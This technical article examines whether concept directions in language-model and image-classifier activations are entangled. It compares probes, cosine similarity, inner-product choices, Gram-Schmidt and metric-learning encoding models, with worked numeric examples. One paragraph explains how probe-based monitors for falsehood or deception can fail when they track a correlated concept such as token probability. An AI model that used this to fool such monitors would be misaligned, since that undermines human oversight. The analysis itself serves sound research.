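# Learned similarity scores as tests of whether concept directions in model activations are entangled

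## Concept directions, pair scorers and three meanings of entanglement

Much interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks, assumes that a concept such as negative sentiment corresponds to a direction in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer. A researcher who knows the direction can measure the concept or change it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes that most studies find these directions one concept at a time and treat the concepts as independent. One way to test whether they are independent is to train a small, separate function that takes two internal representations and returns a score for how alike they are. If representations of two supposedly unrelated concepts get a high score, the concepts may share structure inside the model. There seems to be no standard method or benchmark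 for this test, so the evidence has to come from related work on probes, learned distances, statistical independence and interventions on activations.

### Probes and concept directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector h of d numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). In BERT-base, an early and much studied language model, d is 768. To represent a sentence with one vector, researchers either average its tokens' activations or pick one, often the activation over the final punctuation mark.

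A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label. Negative sentiment and past tense make a convenient pair of concepts to follow. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated some 380,000 sentences from a grammar that fixes the sentiment, tense, voice and domain of each one. "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is negative and past; "As of today, the discredited theory rejects the inconclusive evidence" is negative and present. A logistic regression probe for negative sentiment computes

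p(negative | x) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b until the output agrees with the labels. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. Researchers often take it as the concept direction, meaning a vector in activation space that represents the concept. In work on image classifiers the same object goes by the name of concept activation vector, and Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, report that the classifiers behind such vectors typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy, so the boundary is rarely clean.

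The other common recipe needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the negative sentences, average those of the rest, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses this recipe in its instructions for an automated agent. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the word that carries the concept, and the sentence structure varies from pair to pair so that the direction does not depend on one kind of syntax.

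The concept score of an input x along a direction v is the projection of its activation h(x) onto v, s(x) = v·h(x), with v scaled to unit length if the size of the score matters. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that a probe's output is usually read as how strongly a layer represents the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts two cautions. First, a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random. Second, the model may not rely on a concept when it predicts text, even if a probe can decode that concept.

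Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Suppose another feature varies independently of the label, and its direction is not perpendicular to the concept's. Averaging cancels this feature out, but logistic regression tilts its weight vector away from the feature's direction because the tilt separates the classes more cleanly. Linear discriminant analysis makes a similar correction by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). In the paper's experiments on true and false statements, difference-of-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression, and their directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

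### Geometric, statistical and causal entanglement

Two concept directions, such as v_neg and v_past, are geometrically entangled if they are not orthogonal under a stated inner product, meaning that v_negᵀ M v_past ≠ 0 for a stated positive definite matrix M. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity, but a language model's training gives no reason to prefer it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the model's last step, which compares the final activation with a vector for each possible next word. Applying an invertible linear map to the word vectors and its inverse transpose to the activations can change the angles between directions, but it leaves every next-word probability the same. They propose an inner product that makes two concepts orthogonal when the concepts can vary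 independently, as sentiment and tense do in "praises", "praised", "mocks" and "mocked". Their argument does not extend to the intermediate layers, where most probes operate.

Orthogonality between concept directions can also result from the researcher's processing. The Gram-Schmidt procedure makes any set of linearly independent vectors orthogonal by removing from each vector its components along the earlier ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) trains probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness and applies this procedure to their directions. The largest absolute cosine between any two is then 0.069, which the paper takes as confirmation that orthogonality belongs to the model's own geometry. Testing that claim would require the cosines from before the procedure.

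Statistical entanglement means that two concept scores are dependent over a stated set of inputs, so knowing s_neg(x) gives some information about s_past(x). Correlation is the simplest sign of dependence, but dependent scores can have zero correlation. The definition must state the set of inputs because a researcher can create or remove the dependence by choosing sentences. Mueller and colleagues deliberately created such a dependence, for instance by oversampling positive sentences about science until the two labels reached a correlation fixed in advance. Nicolson and colleagues define a related but stricter property, in which the vector for concept 1 is entangled with concept 2 if every activation that contains concept 2 has a higher projection onto that vector than every activation without it. Real data will seldom meet this condition because it allows no exceptions, and two scores can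 be strongly dependent without meeting it.

Causal entanglement means that changing the activation along one concept direction changes the other concept's representation or its effect on the output. To test for it, a researcher adds a multiple of v_neg to the activation partway through the computation, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the tense has changed. Mueller and colleagues ran such interventions and found that features that looked well separated on correlational measures often shifted several concepts at once.

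A made-up case with four points shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose activations have two coordinates, negative sentiment adds (1, 0), past tense adds (1, 1), and there are equal numbers of each kind of sentence. Sentences with neither property sit at (0, 0), negative present-tense sentences at (1, 0), non-negative past-tense sentences at (1, 1), and negative past-tense sentences at (2, 1). The difference of means recovers (1, 0) for sentiment and (1, 1) for tense. Logistic regression, which on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin, gives (1, −1) for sentiment and (0, 1) for tense. Suppose also that the later layers read sentiment and tense along these classifier directions.

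| Source of the directions | Cosine between them | Correlation of the two concept scores | Effect on tense of adding the sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.95 | None |
| Classifier weights | −0.71 | 0 | Pushes it towards the present |

The classifier weights are clearly entangled geometrically but not statistically. The difference-of-means directions have highly correlated scores, yet adding either direction changes only its own concept. The cosine of 0.71 also depends on the choice of inner product, because the same two directions are orthogonal under M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

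The difference of means also depends on the balance of the sentences. If nine in ten negative sentences are in the past tense but only one in ten of the others are, the difference of means for sentiment moves from (1, 0) to (1.8, 0.8), and the supposed sentiment direction now has a large tense component. Trained probes can have the same problem on real data. Park and colleagues give the example that if French text is disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up gender too.

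### Pair scorers

A pair scorer is a function with trained parameters that takes two representations and returns a similarity, a distance or a match score. The usual baseline is cosine similarity, h₁·h₂ / (‖h₁‖‖h₂‖), which has no trained parameters. One of its several limitations is that it weights every coordinate equally, whether or not that coordinate is related to the concept.

The bilinear form, h₁ᵀMh₂, puts a trained matrix M between the two inputs. M need not be symmetric or positive definite. If M is the identity and both inputs have unit length, the result is the cosine. If M = uvᵀ for two vectors u and v, the score is (u·h₁)(v·h₂), one concept score multiplied by another. So a bilinear scorer with u = v_neg and v = v_past returns a high value whenever the first input is negative and the second is in the past tense, even if the two directions are orthogonal.

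A learned distance, ‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖², first passes the difference between the inputs through a trained matrix B, and low values mean similar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained B so that the distance between two words' activations matched the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree. With A = BᵀB the expression expands to

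h₁ᵀAh₁ + h₂ᵀAh₂ − 2h₁ᵀAh₂

so that fitting B is the same as fitting an inner product. (If B has fewer rows than columns, some differences between activations count for nothing, and distinct inputs can lie at distance zero.) This form is more constrained than the bilinear one, since the result is always symmetric and never negative. It is still in use: *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the same recipe with a B of 64 rows.

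The most flexible scorer is a neural network that takes both vectors as input. Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deep network would almost certainly recover parse trees more accurately than their distance did. They kept the simple form because it tests whether one linear transformation of the space encodes the tree. A network that succeeds supports only the much weaker claim that some function can extract the information from the two vectors.

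### What the scorer compares

Pair scorers can take three quite different kinds of input, and the kind of input limits the conclusion.

| Inputs to the scorer | With sentiment and tense | Entanglement the result can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Two activations | h(x₁) and h(x₂), from two sentences | Statistical, over the sentences used; geometric only under the inner product that the scorer has learned |
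| Two direction vectors | v_neg and v_past | Geometric |
| Two concept scores on the same input | s_neg(x) and s_past(x) | Statistical |

A researcher might train the scorer on activations to score pairs of sentences highly when they share a sentiment, then test it on pairs that share only a tense. If those pairs score higher than pairs that share neither, the part of the activation that the scorer uses for sentiment also varies with tense.

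Direction vectors allow a more direct comparison but provide very little training data. Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts, a large collection for this kind of work, which gives only 351 pairs. A full bilinear matrix for 768-dimensional vectors has 589,824 entries to learn.

Concept scores reduce each activation to one number per concept, so the scorer receives only two numbers per sentence and no other information from the activation. Sentences are easy to obtain, so there is usually enough data. However, any fault in either concept direction also affects the result.

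None of the three comparisons bears directly on causal entanglement, because in none of them does anyone alter the model's computation.

### From a high score to shared structure

The inference under examination has five steps, and each leaves something open.

1. A researcher obtains activations or directions for two concepts and presumes the concepts independent. The label on a direction comes from the data behind it, and may not cover everything that the direction encodes. In an example from Nicolson and colleagues, a vector labelled "striped" may encode red as well.
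2. The researcher trains a scorer on pairs that agree or differ in a concept. Pairs that agree in the concept may also agree in low-level features, which are properties of the input's form such as word overlap, length, punctuation or prompt format. Training can exploit either regularity, and a scorer with enough parameters can simply memorise the pairs.
3. The scorer returns a high value for representations of the two different concepts. A value is high only against a null distribution, the scores that the test gives when the entanglement in question is absent, and someone has to construct that.
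4. The researcher attributes the value to structure that the two concepts share. It could instead be a false match, a high score caused by something other than the shared structure that the researcher is testing for. With a trained scorer there is a further possibility, that the link between the concepts sits in M or B and not in the model.
5. The researcher concludes that the model entangles the two concepts. That conclusion has three possible meanings, and evidence for one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

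The inference matters most where people use probes as monitors, running them on a model's activations to flag falsehood or deception. A monitor whose score partly tracks another concept will raise alarms for the wrong reason, and will fail when the two concepts no longer coincide. Marks and Tegmark's data show how easily this could go unnoticed. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, truth correlated at 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. When the statements contained "not", the correlation was −0.89. A probe that tracked probability would therefore appear to detect truth very well on the plain statements but misclassify most of the negated ones. To check whether probability alone would account for their results, Marks and Tegmark added a set of nonfactual texts with likely and unlikely endings. They also cite earlier truth probes, by other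 researchers, that failed on statements with "not".

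## What cosine similarity between probes shows and misses

The simplest test for entanglement, which needs no trained scorer, is to find a direction for each of two concepts and compute the cosine between them. Researchers read a value near 0 as separation and a value near 1 or −1 as entanglement. However, the cosine may be high because of how they fitted the directions, and it may be zero even though the concepts depend on each other.

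### Beards and neckties

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "smiling" and "wearing necktie". Beards and neckties are in different parts of the picture, but both appear mostly in photographs of men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, to recognise blond hair in these photographs. They then used the activations of the last convolutional layer to fit a direction for each label.

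Their method runs the usual regression backwards, predicting the activation from the label. It chooses w and b to minimise

‖Z − t wᵀ − b‖²

where each row of Z is the activation for one photograph and t holds the labels, +1 or −1. Because the label takes only two values, the best fit passes through the two class averages, and w comes out as (μ₊ − μ₋)/2, which is half the difference of means. It is therefore just as sensitive to unbalanced examples: the average necktie photograph contains more beard than the average photograph without a necktie, and the necktie direction picks this up.

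Erogullari and colleagues present the cosines as a heatmap and don't give a number for beard and necktie. CelebA only has a "no beard" label, so that pair appears with its sign reversed. A second heatmap beside it shows how often the labels occur together. The two heatmaps have much the same blocks, one for labels common in photographs of women and one for labels common in photographs of men. The directions for "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" are very similar, while those for "mustache" and "heavy makeup" point opposite ways.

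To summarise the cosines of one concept with all the others, they define its orthogonality as

Oᵢ = 1 − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)|

where n is the number of concepts. A value of 1 means that the direction is orthogonal to every other, and 0 that it is parallel to every other. The average can hide a single entangled pair. With 40 concepts, a direction that has a cosine of 0.9 with one other direction and 0 with the rest still gets 0.977.

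They then refitted the directions with a penalty for overlap, minimising L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖², where L_CAV is the regression loss above, CCᵀ is the table of pairwise cosines and I is the identity matrix. If α is too large, the fit returns arbitrary orthogonal directions that no longer match their concepts. To check for this, they tracked AUROC, the probability that a photograph with the concept gets a higher concept score than one without it. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perfectly orthogonal and the average AUROC had changed little, though the effect varied by concept, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most.

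The refitted directions also had different effects from the originals when used to change activations. Adding the original necktie direction inside an image generator gave some faces a mustache or glasses along with the tie, and adding the refitted direction mostly avoided this. That comparison used only a few example faces, but a second experiment measured accuracy. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond photographs and 0.5% of the others, so that the classifier would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the rest. Subtracting the original timestamp direction from the activations slightly improved accuracy on stamped test photographs but badly reduced it on clean ones, while subtracting the refitted direction worked well on both.

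The classifier's weights were the same before and after the refit, so the high cosines described the fitted directions at least as much as the network. The low cosines after the refit are not evidence of separation either, because the activations have far more than 40 coordinates, which leaves room to make almost any 40 directions orthogonal. The accuracy after subtraction is better evidence. A further check would be to fit the directions on a balanced sample, in which beards are equally common with and without neckties. Any remaining overlap could not come from the sample, but it could still come from the network, which learned from the same unbalanced photographs.

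The stricter definition of entanglement from Nicolson and colleagues requires one concept's vector to rank activations perfectly by the other concept. This can hold for one vector and fail for the other, whereas cosine similarity is symmetric. They also expect a vector to rank activations perfectly by its own concept, and the two conditions can conflict. Suppose the examples for both concepts include one image that is striped but not red and another that is red but not striped. Each image would have to score higher than the other along the "striped" vector, which is impossible. So a vector that separates its own concept perfectly can be entangled in this sense only if the examples lack such a pair, and the result depends heavily on which images the researcher collected.

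### Probe cosines and shortcut learning

With CelebA there is no independent measure of how far the network itself mixes two concepts. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, instead created the mixing deliberately. He fine-tuned two small language models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, on data in which a superficial cue predicted the correct answer. There were three cues:

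- **Capitals.** In SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, negative sentences were in upper case and positive ones in lower case.
- **Speaker prefix.** In the same dataset, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- **Word overlap.** In MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the cue was the share of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first.

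For the first two, the shortcut ratio is the fraction of training sentences that carry the cue. For word overlap, it is the fraction of examples in which high or low overlap matches the correct answer. The robustness gap is the model's accuracy on a test set where the cue always works minus its accuracy on one where the cue is absent or uninformative. With capitals, Llama's accuracy on clean sentences fell from 93.2% at a ratio of zero to 49.0%, about chance, at 99%. Its gap was 14.4 points at a ratio of 90%, 17.8 at 95% and about 51 at 99%, so most of the increase came between 95% and 99%.

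At regular points during training, Singh fitted two logistic regression probes at every layer, one for the correct label and one for the cue. His measure, Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement (CDRE), is the absolute cosine between their weight vectors. For the sentiment tasks, he fitted the probes on a balanced set of 100 sentences, half with the cue. Balancing reduces the sampling problem seen in CelebA but may not remove it, because if the half with the cue follows the training rule, all its upper-case sentences are negative.

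The paper claims that CDRE in the deeper layers tracks the robustness gap. But it plots CDRE only at the 99% ratio, so we can compare cosines between cues and between models, but not across levels of shortcut prevalence. The cosines below are approximate ranges from the plots.

| Cue, at a 99% ratio | Model | Robustness gap (points) | CDRE in deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 51 | 0.26–0.28 |
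| Capitals | Gemma | 39 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 30 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 15 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 11 | 0.06–0.11 |

The cosine correctly identifies capitals as the most harmful cue, but otherwise predicts the size of the gap poorly. In Llama, the speaker prefix and word overlap have about the same cosine, but the gap for the speaker prefix is twice as large. For capitals, Gemma has a higher cosine than Llama but a smaller gap. Some of this may be noise, since a cosine between probes fitted on 100 sentences is not very precise.

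Singh treats the speaker prefix as a negative control, a cue that probes can easily detect but that stays separate from sentiment. In a second set of runs, with 10,000 training sentences, the prefix's final CDRE was only 0.007 in Llama and 0.009 in Gemma, but the gaps were still 14.0 and 11.5 points. A cosine near zero therefore did not mean that the model ignored the cue.

The same runs tested a training penalty on the alignment between label and cue. It raised accuracy without the cue from 69.6% to 79.6% for capitals in Llama, and from 80.2% to 90.2% for word overlap. It made almost no difference for the speaker prefix. This fits the idea that the penalty helps where the cosine is high, but in the first set of runs the word-overlap cosines were not much higher than those for the speaker prefix. The gains also need replication, because all four (two cues, two models) are exactly 10.0 points.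 The paper's main results use one random seed. An appendix describes runs with other seeds, but the plots label those curves "illustrative seed variants", so it is unclear whether they are measurements.

### Orthogonal directions with dependent scores

A small constructed example shows why a cosine of zero can go with dependent concepts. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with variance 1, and that the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, with covariance matrix

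Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The covariance between the concept scores along two directions u and v is uᵀΣv. The table gives the result for three pairs of directions.

| Directions | Cosine | Correlation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the directions are orthogonal, yet one score predicts the other well. In the second row, the score along (−0.8, 1) is h₂ − 0.8h₁, which is what remains of h₂ after predicting it from h₁. Its covariance with h₁ is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the scores are uncorrelated although the directions are far from orthogonal. The third row uses the principal axes of the data, for which the two measures agree.

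The condition uᵀΣv = 0 is also orthogonality, under the inner product with matrix M = Σ. The ordinary cosine is zero for exactly the same pairs of directions only when Σ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the activations vary equally in all directions.

Correlation does not capture every kind of dependence. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) study when an image classifier's output depends on a concept. They prove that, in three or more dimensions, a linear classifier's output can depend on a concept even if its weight vector w is orthogonal to the concept direction c, and can be independent of the concept even if w and c are not orthogonal.

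One example uses activations spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1. The coordinate axes are orthogonal and the coordinates are uncorrelated, but the coordinates are still dependent because their squares must add up to 1. If the first coordinate is 0.9, no other can exceed 0.44 in size. This dependence becomes very weak with hundreds of dimensions, so the example shows that coordinates along orthogonal directions can be dependent, but not that the problem is large in practice.

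For the other half, they choose w and c with a nonzero inner product η. The concept score is +η or −η with equal probability, and the rest of the activation compensates so that the classifier's output is the same either way. The concept score therefore gives no information about the output. The construction needs a third dimension only because every activation in their proof has length 1. Without that restriction, the second row of the table is a counterexample in two dimensions if the activations are normally distributed, because uncorrelated scores are then independent.

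### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Another difficulty is that a concept can have two directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the vector aᵢ that a feature adds to the activation from the vector bᵢ that a probe uses to recover it. If feature j is present with strength zⱼ, the activation is h = Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ, and the probe for feature i returns

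bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

Probe bᵢ is accurate if its product with its own feature's representation vector, bᵢ·aᵢ, is close to 1 and the interference terms bᵢ·aⱼ are close to 0. Researchers who compare concept directions measure aᵢ·aⱼ and bᵢ·bⱼ, which do not appear in the formula. In one example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but both probes are exact because each is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector.

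Proposition 9 of the paper gives an extreme case. When at most k of the m features are active in each input and the representation has on the order of k² log m dimensions, linear probes can recover every feature to within any chosen error even though the representation vectors are all nearly parallel to one another, and so are the probe vectors. Each feature's representation vector is also almost orthogonal to its own probe vector.

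The construction starts from nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ, one per feature, plus two further vectors a\* and b\* that are nearly orthogonal to all of them and to each other. It then sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*

Suppose λ = 3 and, for simplicity, all the starting vectors are exactly orthogonal with length 1. Any two different representation vectors have cosine 9/10 because they share the component 3a\*, and any two different probe vectors have the same cosine because they share 3b\*. But a\* and b\* are orthogonal, so bᵢ·aⱼ is 0 for different features and bᵢ·aᵢ is 1. A researcher looking at the cosines would conclude that every concept was entangled with every other, even though each probe would read its own concept perfectly.

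Proposition 11 gives the conditions that exclude such cases. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and the recovery error is below ε, the cosine between the vectors of two different features is at most

εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

When γ is 1 and ε approaches 0, this upper limit falls to 0 and each feature's representation vector and probe vector coincide. The usual picture of one direction per concept, all orthogonal, then holds. But small departures from these conditions raise the limit quickly. With γ = 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula allows a cosine of 0.55. With negligible error and vectors 5% longer than 1, it allows 0.42. (In the example with λ = 3, the vectors have length 3.2.) Actual cosines may be much lower than these limits. But computing a cosine discards the lengths of the vectors, so readers cannot tell from a table of cosines alone whether the conditions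 hold.

### The choice of inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. They call such concepts causally separable, and they call this inner product causal. Language and gender are causally separable because either can change without the other, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be in both French and Russian.

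Finding a causal inner product directly would require reliable directions for a very large number of concepts. They get around this with an assumption about words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary: knowing that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. That leads to the formula

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where γ is here the vector that the model's final step uses for a randomly drawn word. The covariance is inverted because x and y are differences between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". Multiplying them by Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns them into vectors for scoring words, and the scores are uncorrelated exactly when ⟨x, y⟩ = 0. This is the condition uᵀΣv = 0 again, applied to the vocabulary. The formula is not the only one that meets the requirement. For d-dimensional vectors the theory leaves d quantities free, and the researchers fix them by taking the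 simplest option.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" compared inner products on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Under the ordinary dot product, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped strongly with many concepts that are separable from it. Most of that overlap disappeared under the causal inner product. English-to-French, by contrast, overlapped little with the other language pairs under the dot product but a lot with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish under the causal one. The model and word pairs were the same in both cases, so whether concepts looked entangled or separate depended on M, the matrix that defines the inner product. The dot product still did better than expected, and much better than a randomly generated M, which showed no sensible pattern.

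Using this inner product to test for entanglement is partly circular, since its purpose is to make separable concepts orthogonal. The concepts could still have turned out not to be orthogonal, because the formula uses only the covariance of the vocabulary and none of the 27 concept directions. But for any two directions that are not parallel, some M makes them orthogonal, so orthogonality is evidence about the model only if the researcher chose M for other reasons, before looking at the angle.

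### Orthogonality after Gram-Schmidt

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* reports a maximum cosine of 0.069 after the Gram-Schmidt procedure. This figure needs the same care, because the procedure is designed to make directions orthogonal. For two directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1 with cosine c, it keeps v₁ and replaces v₂ with v₂ − cv₁. The dot product of the new vector with v₁ is c − c = 0, so two directions with an original cosine of 0.95 end up as orthogonal as two with an original cosine of 0.05. If anything, 0.069 is surprisingly high, because an exact calculation would leave only rounding error.

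Orthogonalizing concept directions in sequence leaves the first unchanged and removes from each later one whatever it shares with those before it. If two unit vectors have cosine c, the second keeps a length of √(1 − c²), which is 0.999 for a cosine of 0.05 but only 0.31 for one of 0.95. Reporting these lengths, or the raw cosines, would show how much the original directions overlapped. The order also matters, because if toxicity came before sentiment, any common component would count as toxicity.

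Gram-Schmidt can even introduce statistical entanglement. In the covariance example, the scores along (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) are uncorrelated. Gram-Schmidt changes the second direction to (0, 1), which raises the correlation between the scores to 0.8. A researcher who needs orthogonal directions can still use the procedure, but should measure again how well each new direction predicts its concept. They would also need to ablate one direction to find out whether the other concept stays intact.

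## Learned distances over linguistic features

The methods so far find a direction for each concept and then compare the directions. Metric Learning Encoding Models (MLEMs) instead start from sentences with known linguistic features, such as tense or whether the subject is singular or plural, and learn how far apart a difference in each feature moves two sentences in a layer's activation space. An MLEM can also give a weight to each pair of features, but whether this weight directly tests if the two share structure depends on how the method records the differences between sentences.

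### From sentence pairs to feature weights

Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*. They wrote grammars that generate sentences and label each one with its features. One dataset has 522 very short sentences, such as "I play", labeled with 9 features, and another has 7,680 sentences with relative clauses, labeled with 14 features.

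The 2026 revision of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of the relative-clause dataset that crosses two grammatical features. Attachment site is whether the relative clause follows the subject or the object of the main verb. Clause type is the role of "who" within the clause.

| Attachment site | "who" is the subject | "who" is the object |
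|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The woman who sees the girl likes the queen. | The woman who the girl sees likes the queen. |
| Main object | The woman sees the girl who likes the queen. | The woman likes the girl who the queen sees. |

Ten more features cover the number, gender and frequency of the three nouns and the choice of verb. All four constructions use the same small vocabulary, so the words alone do not reveal the structure.

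The neural distance between two sentences is the Euclidean distance between their activations, taken from a special token at the start of the input for BERT and from the final full stop for later models. The feature difference between the sentences is a vector δ with one entry per feature. In the 2024 work on BERT, an entry is 1 if the sentences differ in that feature and 0 otherwise. The 2026 revision keeps this rule for categories such as tense, but uses the absolute difference for ordered features such as word frequency. Neither coding keeps the sign of the difference, so δ shows that two sentences differ in tense but not which is past and which is present.

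An MLEM predicts the neural distance as

√(δᵀWδ)

where W is a learned symmetric matrix with one row and one column per feature. With two features, the expression under the root is W₁₁δ₁² + W₂₂δ₂² + 2W₁₂δ₁δ₂. The diagonal entries are weights for single features, and the off-diagonal entry W₁₂ is a weight for differing in both.

This method applies a trained matrix to the linguistic features, whereas the pair scorers described earlier apply one to the activations. The matrix is therefore small, with only 78 separate entries for 12 features. Because the neural distance has no trained part, the fit cannot create a link between two features by distorting the activation space.

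W must be positive definite, meaning that δᵀWδ is positive for every nonzero δ. The 2026 revision guarantees this by writing W as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and training L. The work on BERT used a simpler model with a diagonal matrix and no negative weights.

Jalouzot and colleagues present the constraint as a way to preserve the properties of a distance, including the triangle inequality, under which a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. This works when W is diagonal, but the unsigned coding can break the triangle inequality when W has off-diagonal entries. Suppose the first feature is tense, the diagonal entries are 1 and W₁₂ is −0.9. A past and a present sentence that match in the second feature are at distance 1. A future sentence that differs from both in the second feature is at distance √0.2, or about 0.45, from each, so the detour through it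 is about 0.89, shorter than the direct distance. The model can still predict distances well, but its predictions may not form a metric.

The two versions also train W differently. The 2024 paper minimises

Σ (δᵀWδ − D²)² + λ‖W‖²

where the sum is over pairs of sentences, D is the neural distance, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The 2026 revision maximises the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances, which compares only their rank order. Ranks change in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation to them.

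The researchers measure a feature's importance by shuffling its differences across held-out sentence pairs and checking how much the model's predictions worsen. The later versions measure this as a drop in Spearman correlation. If tense has high importance, sentences that differ in tense tend to be farther apart. Shuffling can mislead when features are correlated, because one can partly substitute for another. The 2024 paper used conditional permutation, which is designed for correlated features, while the 2026 revision uses a dataset in which the features are nearly uncorrelated.

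### Results on synthetic data and language models

An older method, representational similarity analysis, correlates two tables of distances, such as one from features and one from activations. Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis first learns a weight for each feature. A November 2025 revision of *Metric Learning Encoding Models: A Multivariate Framework for Interpreting Neural Representations* reports that MLEMs recovered the true feature importances in synthetic data better than the reweighted method and were more robust to noise on real language data. Synthetic data suits this test because the true importances are known, but a method can rank features correctly without measuring how much two of them overlap.

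Ordinary linear classifiers could read the main features almost perfectly from every layer of BERT, so their accuracy could not show where a feature became prominent, but MLEMs did find differences between layers. In a short conference paper with the same title as the 2024 one, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) report that attachment site had negligible importance in the early layers, then rose in importance by more than three orders of magnitude at layer 5. In a picture of layer 7, the sentences clustered by subject number, then within those clusters by attachment site, and then by verb.

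The 2024 paper checks such profiles in two ways. In an untrained BERT, the importances changed little from layer to layer, which suggests that the changes across layers in trained BERT come from training and not from the method. In 25 other trained copies of BERT, the main features of the short sentences had the same order of importance: question or statement, then type of subject, tense and person.

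The 2026 revision covers 43 models with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. The Spearman correlation on held-out sentences was about 0.2 in the first and last layers and peaked at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers, so even there the 12 features leave much of the order of the distances unexplained. Models from the same family or released around the same time had similar importance profiles, and the type of architecture had little effect. The researchers excluded one Pythia model because its profile was degenerate and did not match its neighbours. They suspected a corrupted file, but excluding it also makes families look slightly more uniform.

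Jalouzot and colleagues also tried joining the activations of all the tokens into one long vector instead of using the full stop alone. They abandoned this because the distances depended on which words the sentences contained rather than on the linguistic features. The choice of activations can therefore affect whether a learned distance mostly reflects vocabulary or reflects grammar, even when the sentences and model are the same.

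### Dot products and the missing sign

A calculation on invented activations shows what W could reveal about entanglement. Suppose each activation is a sum of concept directions, h = Σₖ zₖvₖ, where zₖ is 1 if the sentence has feature k and 0 if it does not. The squared distance between two sentences is then

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = Σⱼ Σₖ Δzⱼ Δzₖ (vⱼ·vₖ)

where Δzₖ is the difference between the sentences in feature k. This has the same form as δᵀWδ, with Wⱼₖ = vⱼ·vₖ. The off-diagonal entries of W would be dot products between concept directions, and dividing each one by √(WⱼⱼWₖₖ) would give the cosine. An MLEM could then measure geometric entanglement without anyone fitting the directions separately.

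But the formula requires the sign of each difference. Let v₁ = (1, 0) be the direction for negative sentiment and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for past tense. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6.

| Pair of sentences | Squared distance | Signed difference | MLEM coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive present, negative present | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Positive present, positive past | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
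| Positive present, negative past | 3.2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Positive past, negative present | 0.8 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

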